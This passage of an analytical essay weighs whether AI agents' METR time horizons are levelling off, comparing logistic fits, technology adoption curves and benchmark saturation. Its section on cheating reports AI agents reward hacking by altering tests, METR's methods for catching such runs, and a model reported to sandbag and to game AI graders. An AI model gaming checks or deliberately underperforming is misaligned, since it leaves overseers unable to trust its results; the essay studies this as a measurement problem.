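We can estimate the single logistic's ceiling from its inflection date, 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is symmetrical around its inflection, so its values at equal times before and after that date average half the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 came out 51 days before the inflection, and GPT-5 came out 62 days after it. Their horizons on the TH1 tasks are about 110 and 138 minutes, which average 124, so the estimated ceiling is about 248 minutes, or a little over four hours.

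The fitted curve does not have to pass exactly through these two points, but its small error limits how far it can be from them. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total squared error of 411. Even if the curve fitted the other 13 models perfectly and was 14 minutes too high for both o3 and GPT-5, the ceiling would be no more than 277 minutes (4 hours 37 minutes).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data and ten weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded. METR used the same TH1 tasks, so the estimate is directly comparable to the data, and this next record exceeds the highest ceiling the fit allows.

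One estimate with wide error bars is not decisive. The upper limit of METR's interval was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data, and the true horizon could also be below 277 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provides much stronger evidence against the ceiling. METR measured it on the newer TH1.1 tasks, where o3 and GPT-5 have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes. With the same inflection date, the ceiling on this scale would be about 5.6 hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about 12 hours, more than twice that ceiling, though the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is just below it.

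Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the next model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis to their chart, marked with a star, and ranks their paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. The essay treats their curve as a prediction, although Ge and colleagues say they are not making one. The criticism is still relevant because the fitted curve was their evidence that the inflection point had passed.

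The two-part model is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues' projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. If we start from o3's time horizon of 121 minutes and double it every 207 days, the exponential reaches about 8 hours in June 2026. Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours four months earlier, so both projections were probably too low.

But a fitted ceiling that is too low doesn't by itself show that the logistic shape is wrong. The two-part model allows the horizon to grow less than fourfold after the reasoning inflection in June 2026. Base capability had already passed half its ceiling by then, so it can less than double, and the boost from reasoning can at most double. This limits the horizon to about 32 hours. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every four months would exceed this limit within six months. The TH1.1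 tasks cannot show whether this happened, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours on them unreliable.

### The slow stretch of 2025

The slowdown that the single logistic fitted was present in the data. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues give for o3. The record had therefore grown by less than half in seven months, a doubling time of about 389 days, which is almost twice the long-run figure of 207 days. In late November 2025, the check for a passed inflection would have looked nearly satisfied.

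Opus 4.5 changed the result within days. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled about every 159 days, slightly faster than METR's figure of 165 days for models since 2023 on the same tasks.

Noise could explain much of the slow stretch. If horizons had doubled every 165 days, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have had a horizon about 1.7 times as long as its estimate, a gap within the usual error for a single model. The slowdown also looks larger because the stretch starts with o3. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was so far above the long-run trend that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.006), so a return to the trend looks like slower growth.

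The choice of tasks also matters. Between o3 and GPT-5, the doubling time was about 345 days on the older TH1 tasks but 137 days on TH1.1, which is close to the average for recent years. So at least the first half of the slow stretch was largely specific to the older tasks.

The recovery that Opus 4.5 brought at the 50% success rate did not appear at 80%. The Decoder reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for the model, about the same as for older models. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost eleven times as long, whereas Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six for earlier models. Opus 4.5 could complete more of the long tasks but was no more reliable on shorter ones.

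### Rescuing the hypothesis with new waves

A horizon above the fitted ceiling rules out a single logistic curve, but growth could still come in successive S-curves, each from a new method with its own ceiling. Ge and colleagues already treat reasoning as one such curve. They could account for Opus 4.5 and its successors by adding another, for instance from larger models or AI assistance with research.

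A logistic fit cannot reveal a new wave of growth until that wave is well under way. Modis calculates that one S-curve follows another most smoothly if the new process is 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. If each has a ceiling of 100, the total is then 93, and a logistic curve fitted to it would probably give a ceiling near 100, although the true ceiling is 200. Sandberg and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with two simulated epidemics, each spreading through a small group first and a much larger one later. The case numbers are indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases give almost no information about how the disease will spread in the larger group.

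Adding waves after the fact makes the hypothesis compatible with almost any data. To make it testable, its supporters would have to name the method behind the next wave and estimate its ceiling before the results come in. The two-part model comes close, since its limit of about 32 hours holds unless another breakthrough occurs. But supporters would also have to specify what counts as a breakthrough, or they could explain away any AI model that exceeds the limit.

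Those who expect exponential growth to continue also need to explain why new waves should keep arriving. For people without an explanation, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default. Under this law, a process of unknown cause should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. If the trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the law gives a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within the next two.

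This figure depends on the choice of starting date. For the faster trend that began in 2024 and has lasted two years, the same rule gives a 50% chance of ending within two more years. Lindy's law also does not estimate the ceiling. It is a useful warning against assuming that a trend is about to end just because someone is analysing it, but better estimates require evidence about the methods and resources driving the growth.

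## What adoption curves of earlier technologies can and cannot show

Much of the S-curve's reputation comes from how new products spread. Almost every successful one has gained users slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. This pattern is limited evidence that AI progress will level off too, because adoption curves show the number of users, whereas a time horizon measures what a machine can do.

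### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The classic case is hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began planting on a large scale in the early 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to its spread in each state and in smaller crop districts. He described each area with three numbers: when planting took off, how fast it spread and where it levelled off.

A logistic curve grows by b · F · (1 − F) per year, where F is the share of the eventual total that has already switched. Adoption starts slowly because few farmers have results to show their neighbours, is fastest in the middle, and slows near the end because few farmers are left to persuade. Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that when b equals 1, an area goes from 12% to 88% of its eventual total in four years.

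Profit accounted for much of the difference between areas in how early and how fast farmers adopted hybrid corn. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, so good land gained more bushels per acre. Iowa farmers switched early and fast, while parts of Alabama reached 10% adoption more than a decade after parts of Iowa. Even in Iowa, almost no farmers planted only hybrid seed the first year they tried it.

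Sociologists put more weight on differences between people. Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) became the standard work, sorted adopters into groups from innovators to laggards. If people's readiness to adopt follows a bell curve, the running total of adopters is S-shaped even if nobody imitates anybody. Griliches found that living standards did not explain the differences between states, but accepted that such factors may decide which farmer adopts first. With or without imitation, the curve levels off because the number of possible adopters is limited.

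That limit can be lower than the whole population. By 1959, hybrid seed covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but it had settled at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where it was often unprofitable. Griliches warned that the limit is not "unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it.

Frank Bass made imitation the basis of a sales forecast in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). His equation, in the notation of *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, is

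f/(1 − F) = p + q · F,

where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product and f is the share who buy it per year. The left side is the rate at which people who have not yet bought the product do so. It depends on outside influences such as advertising (p) and on imitation of earlier buyers (q). The model also assumes a target group of fixed size, all of whom eventually buy, as *The Bass Model* makes explicit.

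First purchases peak when F reaches (q − p)/(2q), which happens after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes after 2.54/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual buyers own the product. The table applies these values to a market of 100 million households.

| Year | Households that own the product | New buyers per year |
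|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 million |
| 2 | 8.5 million | 5.7 million |
| 4 | 23 million | 9.1 million |
| 6 | 44 million | 11.0 million |
| 8 | 65 million | 9.7 million |
| 10 | 81 million | 6.3 million |
| 12 | 91 million | 3.4 million |

With p at 0.0007 instead, the peak comes after 16.5 years. The size of the market doesn't affect the timing. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and date of their sales peaks well. Sales to new buyers fall after the peak because most households already own the product, even if the product is improving as fast as ever.

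### Performance has no population to fill

A technology can keep improving after its adoption curve flattens. By 1960, hybrid seed covered about 96% of American corn acreage, so its adoption curve was almost flat. But corn yields rose rapidly over the rest of the century, as the economists Meyers and Rhode point out.

Performance can still level off for other reasons. Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, argued that a technology improves slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, and then slowly again as it nears a natural limit. A different technology with a higher limit may then start a new S-curve. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes this pattern as common in engineering.

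Foster's argument is most convincing where physics sets the limit. Coal-fired power stations turn roughly a third of the energy in their fuel into electricity. Even raising that to two thirds would only double the electricity from each tonne of coal (Farmer and Lafond, 2015, *How predictable is technological progress?*). An engineer could have worked this out without fitting a curve to past efficiency, but no comparable limit is known for time horizons.

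Foster's curve also relates performance to developers' effort, rather than only to time. If each further gain takes more effort but effort grows exponentially, performance can still grow exponentially over time. A straight line on METR's chart is therefore compatible with diminishing returns, as long as spending and research keep growing fast enough.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year. In 1936, Theodore Wright had proposed that the cost of aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so his rule depends on how much has been made rather than on time.

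Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four related formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One of the more flexible formulas, which combined these two laws, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

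The two laws give similar forecasts because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every few years, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling becomes a roughly fixed percentage fall per year. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount.

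The predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law would differ if annual production stopped growing. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%, and cumulative production grows by 30% a year. Both laws then predict that costs will fall by 57% over ten years. If annual production instead stays at its current level, Wright's law predicts a fall of only 32%, while Moore's law still predicts 57%. Under Wright's law, improvement can therefore slow when adoption levels off.

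None of the six formulas includes a lowest possible cost, so Nagy and colleagues did not directly compare S-curves with exponentials. But if the costs of most of these technologies had levelled off during the period, Moore's law would have predicted them poorly.

### Improvement as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond added a way to calculate how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

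yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the forecast starts from the new, lower cost.

Unlike a random walk, METR's regression line does not shift up by the full gain when one model lands above it, so METR's forecast treats most of that gain as temporary. A real advance in AI would probably last, as in the random walk, but an error in measuring one model would not affect the next. Measured time horizons reflect both real advances and measurement errors, so a forecast should start somewhere between the trend line and the latest estimate.

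In the random walk, the variance of the forecast error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated drift. In practice, squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones.

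Farmer and Lafond tested the method with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, but few of their series were long enough to test this well.

Their forecast for solar panels shows how much uncertainty remains even with a long record. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and if that trend continued, the 2030 price would be less than a fifth of the 2013 price. But they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

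Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested. This is a reason to prefer METR's doubling time since 2019 (196 days) to its doubling time since 2024 (89 days), unless the underlying growth rate has changed, which would make the older data misleading.

They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. If we extend their fitted relationship to the growth of METR's time horizon since 2019, a typical yearly shock would change the horizon by a factor of 2.7. This estimate is rough because the horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 costs fell.

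### Steps and successive waves

In 2005, Sood and Tellis tested whether technical performance follows an S-curve and found that most technologies did not follow one smooth curve. Long periods without improvement alternated with sudden large gains. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put it ahead again. An observer could easily have mistaken the stagnation for a natural limit.

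Some researchers have given up on the S-curve, but *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) still treats it as a systematic pattern and asks why it should appear if entrepreneurs can choose how a technology develops. Both views can be right, since an S-curve may describe the general course of a technology without predicting when the next improvement will come.

Computing is the best-known example of successive technologies together producing a long exponential trend. Berleant (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, cites Steve Jurvetson's chart of 120 years of Moore's law, which begins long before the microchip. Early machines used mechanical parts and relays, which were slow because they had to move pieces of metal. Vacuum tubes were much faster but large, hot and unreliable. Transistors largely solved these problems, and integrated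 circuits removed the need to wire transistors together one by one.

Such a sequence can look almost exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years, follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.6 a year, and has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Total performance then grows tenfold over any ten years, with 2.4-fold growth in one half of each decade and 4.1-fold in the other. On a logarithmic chart, the individual S-curves appear only as small ripples.

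In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by an average of 39% a year for 38 years, or roughly a hundred-millionfold in total. They cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

One part of a technology can also reach a plateau while another keeps improving. Processor clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips became too hot, but chipmakers kept adding transistors and processor cores. Someone who measured only clock speed would have missed the continued growth in total computing power.

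### AI users and AI capability

ChatGPT's weekly user count is an adoption series whose upper limit is the world's population. The figures below come from *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcements by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
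| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The number of ChatGPT users doubled in about six months and doubled again in the next eight, but grew by only a quarter between October 2025 and the end of August 2026. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, attributes the slowdown in late 2025 to users' dislike of GPT-5 and to stronger competition. ChatGPT approached a billion users seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

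A logistic curve would have given a misleading ceiling here too. Growth of 25% in ten and a half months means a doubling time of about 33 months. With an early doubling time of seven months and 900 million users, the formula from the logistic section puts the ceiling at about 1.14 billion. ChatGPT passed that ceiling within about two months. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave a new total of 1.2 billion in early November.

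The size of the world's population clearly did not cause the slowdown either, although the round numbers in OpenAI's announcements make the exact timing of that slowdown uncertain. With a ceiling of eight billion people, the doubling time at 900 million users would be only 13% longer than at the start. ChatGPT could also level off because people move to a rival, while total AI use keeps growing. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that the companies are difficult to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users and its competitors report monthly ones.

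Capability growth did not slow when ChatGPT's user growth did. METR's record time horizon more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, and the best public ECI scores kept rising at roughly their usual rate.

The share of companies using AI cannot exceed 100%, and it seemed to level off in 2025, while the record time horizon grew about fivefold between February and November of that year. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from a US Census Bureau survey that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Several private surveys also suggested slower growth or a decline.

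AI use later appeared to surge in the Census survey, but much of the increase may have come from a change of wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI was around 12% in September 2025, 30% in February 2026 and 41% by early October. Only the last two figures are based on the same question. Since 19 October 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which may affect the results again.

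Other surveys report much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) gives the US figure from the same survey as 78%. Any claim that adoption is nearing its ceiling therefore depends heavily on who answers and what counts as use.

A yes-or-no measure also doesn't show how much each company uses AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Iowa's farmers similarly began by planting hybrid seed on part of their land. Even if every company used AI, the amount of work done with it could grow many times over. It could also grow for years without any improvement in the models, as companies found more uses for existing ones.

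### How adoption and capability affect each other

The two curves can diverge for a long time, but they are financially linked. According to Mint, big technology companies plan to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimates that they need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify this spending, compared with about $50 billion when the article appeared. Most of that revenue would have to come from businesses. If it doesn't, the technology companies may buy less computing power for developing new models.

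The number of users is a poor guide to this revenue. Between February and December 2026, OpenAI's paying customers rose by about 70%, from around 60 million to more than 100 million, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third. PYMNTS also reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue because of its popularity with businesses. A plateau in users would threaten investment only if spending per user did not rise enough to compensate. Investors can also pay for new computing capacity before the revenue arrives, so any effect on capability could be delayed.

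Use can improve models more directly by giving developers feedback, including on where the models fail. If this feedback is important, progress may follow something like Wright's law and slow when use stops growing. But developers can also learn from their own experiments and tests, so it is unclear how strong this effect is.

Better models can speed up adoption and raise its ceiling. Griliches found that farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable, and an AI agent that can complete longer tasks is useful to more businesses. A real plateau in capability might eventually lower the ceiling on adoption, but in the short run adoption could keep rising because many companies have not yet made full use of existing models.

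### The historical record as a prior

Exponential improvement has often lasted for decades. The table compares the total improvement in five cost series from Farmer and Lafond with the growth in METR's 50% time horizon from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Measure | Years covered | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, US | 78 | about 2 halvings of cost |
| Solar panels | 57 | 11 halvings |
| Transistors | 37 | 27 halvings |
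| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36 | 23 halvings |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | about 15 halvings |
| METR's 50% horizon | 7 | 14 doublings |

The AI trend is young in years, but it has already gone through more doublings than solar panels and about half as many as transistors. If trends end when people run out of ways to improve a technology, or when each doubling needs too large an increase in resources, doublings may be a better guide than years to when a trend will end. In that case, AI's fast growth would bring it to a limit sooner. The comparison is rough, though, because a doubling of task length and a halving of cost are different kinds of progress.

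Most of these series give only a minimum length for the trend, because the data stop before the trend does. Many of the chemical series in Farmer and Lafond's set, for example, end around 1972 because they come from a book published that year.

Some trends ended or reversed. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. The price of coal itself had no long-term downward trend. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts commodities like coal with technologies, whose costs people can often keep reducing. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so at current fuel prices and efficiency, the total could fall by only 60% even if everything else became free. An AI agent could meet a similar limit if most of its skills kept improving but one that it needs for long tasks did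 not.

The historical samples also overrepresent successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and left out 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of continuous data, which excludes technologies that failed early. Predictions made in advance have a worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT Technology Review's forecasts of breakthrough technologies were poor.

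AI agents have already improved for seven years, so trends that stopped after a promising start are a more relevant comparison than the many technologies that never improved. Such stops are probably more common than the surviving records suggest, because those records favour long-lived successes. The records support expecting growth to continue over the next year or two, with a wide margin of error, but they don't show when a plateau would come. For a decade ahead, they are weak evidence that progress will be slower than a simple extrapolation predicts, and their bias is a reason to lean further towards that view.

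## Checking whether the test has run out before the models have

By spring 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best AI models could not do, so its chart could barely show whether the models were still improving. A test in this state can make steady progress look like a plateau or hide a real plateau. Defective tasks, the handling of cheating and the absence of unreleased models can mislead in similar ways.

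### Too few hard tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's TH1.1 set take people eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it gave the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower end is below the 12 hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, and the upper end is more than two doublings above it, so the result is compatible with both no growth and very fast growth.

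METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails some tasks and completes others. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, it is hard to put an upper limit on its ability. If success declines with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models with horizons of 60 and 200 hours would differ by only about one success on the five longest tasks.

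Shorter tasks cannot make up for this. If the success curve kept the same steepness, a rise in the horizon from 16 to 64 hours would hardly change the success rate on one-hour tasks. The rate would rise from 67% to 89% on eight-hour tasks and from 35% to 68% on 30-hour tasks, but 197 of the 228 tasks take less than eight hours.

Suppose a model completes three out of five 16-hour tasks. Its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be between 15% and 95%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 3 to 280 hours. With 30 successes out of 50 tasks, the horizon range would shrink to 13 to 44 hours. In practice, the many shorter tasks rule out the lowest values, because a model with a three-hour horizon would fail a lot of them, but nothing comparable rules out the highest values.

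METR's intervals show this pattern. The lower end stays at roughly half the estimate, but the upper end rises further above it once the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, about 30 hours.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
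| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty in a model's estimate. On the older TH1 set, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. It fell to 2.3 times when METR more than doubled the number of long tasks. But even the larger set was too small for Opus 4.6, which came out a few weeks later. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

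Plotting "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 can create a false plateau. The figure is a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored value. If four successive models had horizons of 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours and a chart showed the last three at 16, growth would appear to stop even though it had not slowed. A regression designed for censored data avoids this mistake by treating a fitted value of 50 hours as compatible with "at least 16", whereas an ordinary regression would count it as a large error.

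The 80% horizon offers another check. After the Mythos result, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's chart. The cognitive scientist Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks had run out only at the 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right about 80%, because that horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon and falls where METR has many more tasks. If the 80% horizon keeps rising at its usual rate, the models are still improving, even when the 50% horizon is too long for the tasks to measure. A stall in the 80% horizon would be weaker evidence that the models have stopped improving, because the two horizons can diverge, as they did for Opus 4.5.

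Measures without a pass mark are also harder to exhaust. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

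These results can distinguish between models that would all pass or all fail a task with a single threshold. But volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so further gains may be getting harder for both people and AI models. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### How TH2 extends the range

A test can become too easy while its replacement is still being built. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR was already building longer tasks because leading models could complete many of the existing ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even TH1.1, then less than a month old, as nearly saturated. The replacement, TH2, followed in November 2026. If horizons doubled every four months, they grew eightfold in the year between the first report and TH2.

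TH2 adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America. The lengths of these tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be expensive, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, so four attempts, about the usual number, would cost $32,000. He also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend several weeks on a task, because some would have to leave their jobs.

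METR had relied on estimated human times for long tasks before. In TH1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, one fewer than in TH1. An estimated time makes a task's horizontal position on the success curve uncertain, in addition to the usual uncertainty about whether a model will complete it.

Errors in these estimates could bend the growth curve where the new tasks begin. If TH2's added tasks were really half as long as estimated, models would seem to gain an extra doubling as they started to complete them. If the tasks were twice as long as estimated, models would seem to lose a doubling, which would look like a four-month stall at a rate of four months per doubling. METR can check for this by running the same models on the old and new task sets, and by seeing whether the trend changes when it leaves out tasks with estimated times. The second check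 will be weak as long as so few long tasks have measured times.

Adding longer tasks would also keep the test useful for less time than one might expect. Lee suggests that tasks of 40, 80, 160 hours and so on would extend it by at least a couple more years. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 160 takes 3.7 doublings, which is about 26 months at the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, but 15 months if the horizon doubles every four. The estimates would become unreliable before then, because METR also needs tasks well beyond the horizon it wants to measure.

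### Defective tasks

Scores can also level off because some tasks are impossible to pass. MMLU, a once-popular set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to computer science, is an example. Lee reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that does not cheat can hardly score above 93%.

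The scores rose by less than four points in two years, but the models had little room to do better. If both models got every faulty question wrong, GPT-4 missed about 7.6% of the sound questions and GPT-4.1 missed about 3.5%, a drop of more than half.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, has a similar fault. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed the tests for those 82 would score about 84%, and its developer might conclude that the model had reached a limit.

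OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores, since a model that has memorized the published solution can pass even a test that rejects other correct answers. Scores on a benchmark with both faults can stall while models improve, or rise only because models have memorized more. OpenAI no longer considers SWE-bench Verified a useful measure of coding ability. A 2026 audit also found defective tasks in SWE-bench Pro, its harder replacement.

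METR has also had to fix its own tasks. When it moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 and revised another 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

Defective tasks distort a time horizon more when it is measured at a higher success rate. If 5% of tasks at every length were impossible to pass, then with a success curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, a horizon read directly from the success rates would be about 10% too short at 50% and 25% too short at 80%. At 95% there would be no horizon, because even a perfect model would pass only 95% of the shortest tasks. This weakens Marcus's suggestion that 95% leaves the most room, because some of that room may consist of broken tasks that no model could pass.

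Measuring horizons at very high success rates requires far more tasks. A 99% horizon might need about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with defects in well under 1% of them. Many of these tasks would have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time reliably.

The best check is to examine the tasks that all strong models fail. If a skilled person can complete such a task and pass its scoring program, the task is probably sound and the models' failure is informative. If correct solutions fail, the task should not count. Auditors should also inspect some tasks that models pass, because scoring errors can let wrong answers through and an audit confined to failures will tend to raise scores.

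### Cheating and test conditions

AI agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent might alter the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program. METR searches for such runs with keywords, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

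How an evaluator counts cheating can determine whether growth seems to have stopped. In June 2026 METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, had a horizon of 12 hours, so the new result ranges from slightly lower to more than 22 times as long. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not regard the results as robust.

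Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving these runs out gives a horizon in between, but that horizon is too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, because many of its failures are then left out.

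Even a consistent rule for scoring cheating can still produce a false plateau. If METR always counts cheating as failure and each new model cheats more often, the measured horizon can stay flat while the models become more capable. The most informative remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. Until then, METR can publish the horizon under each rule, along with how often each model cheated. A plateau that appears under only one rule is weak evidence of a technical limit.

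Newer models still pose this problem. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, warns users of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Reward hacking can inflate a score, while sandbagging can lower it and look like a plateau.

Test conditions affect results even when a model doesn't cheat. With TH1.1, METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the older tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon was 35% shorter with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% longer. For the other three, the difference was under 20%. Scores for GPT-4o and o3 were lower with Inspect by a statistically significant amount. However, the change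 in software explained much less of the overall revision than the change in tasks did.

The amount of computing a tester allows can also change the ranking. In results thezvi quotes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting but ties with its main rivals at 62 points at the next setting down. Testers who use lower settings to cut costs could therefore miss a gain. METR checks whether each model had a large enough budget for its tasks. When it changes the software or settings, it needs to rerun some older models to separate the effect of the new conditions from progress.

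### Missing models

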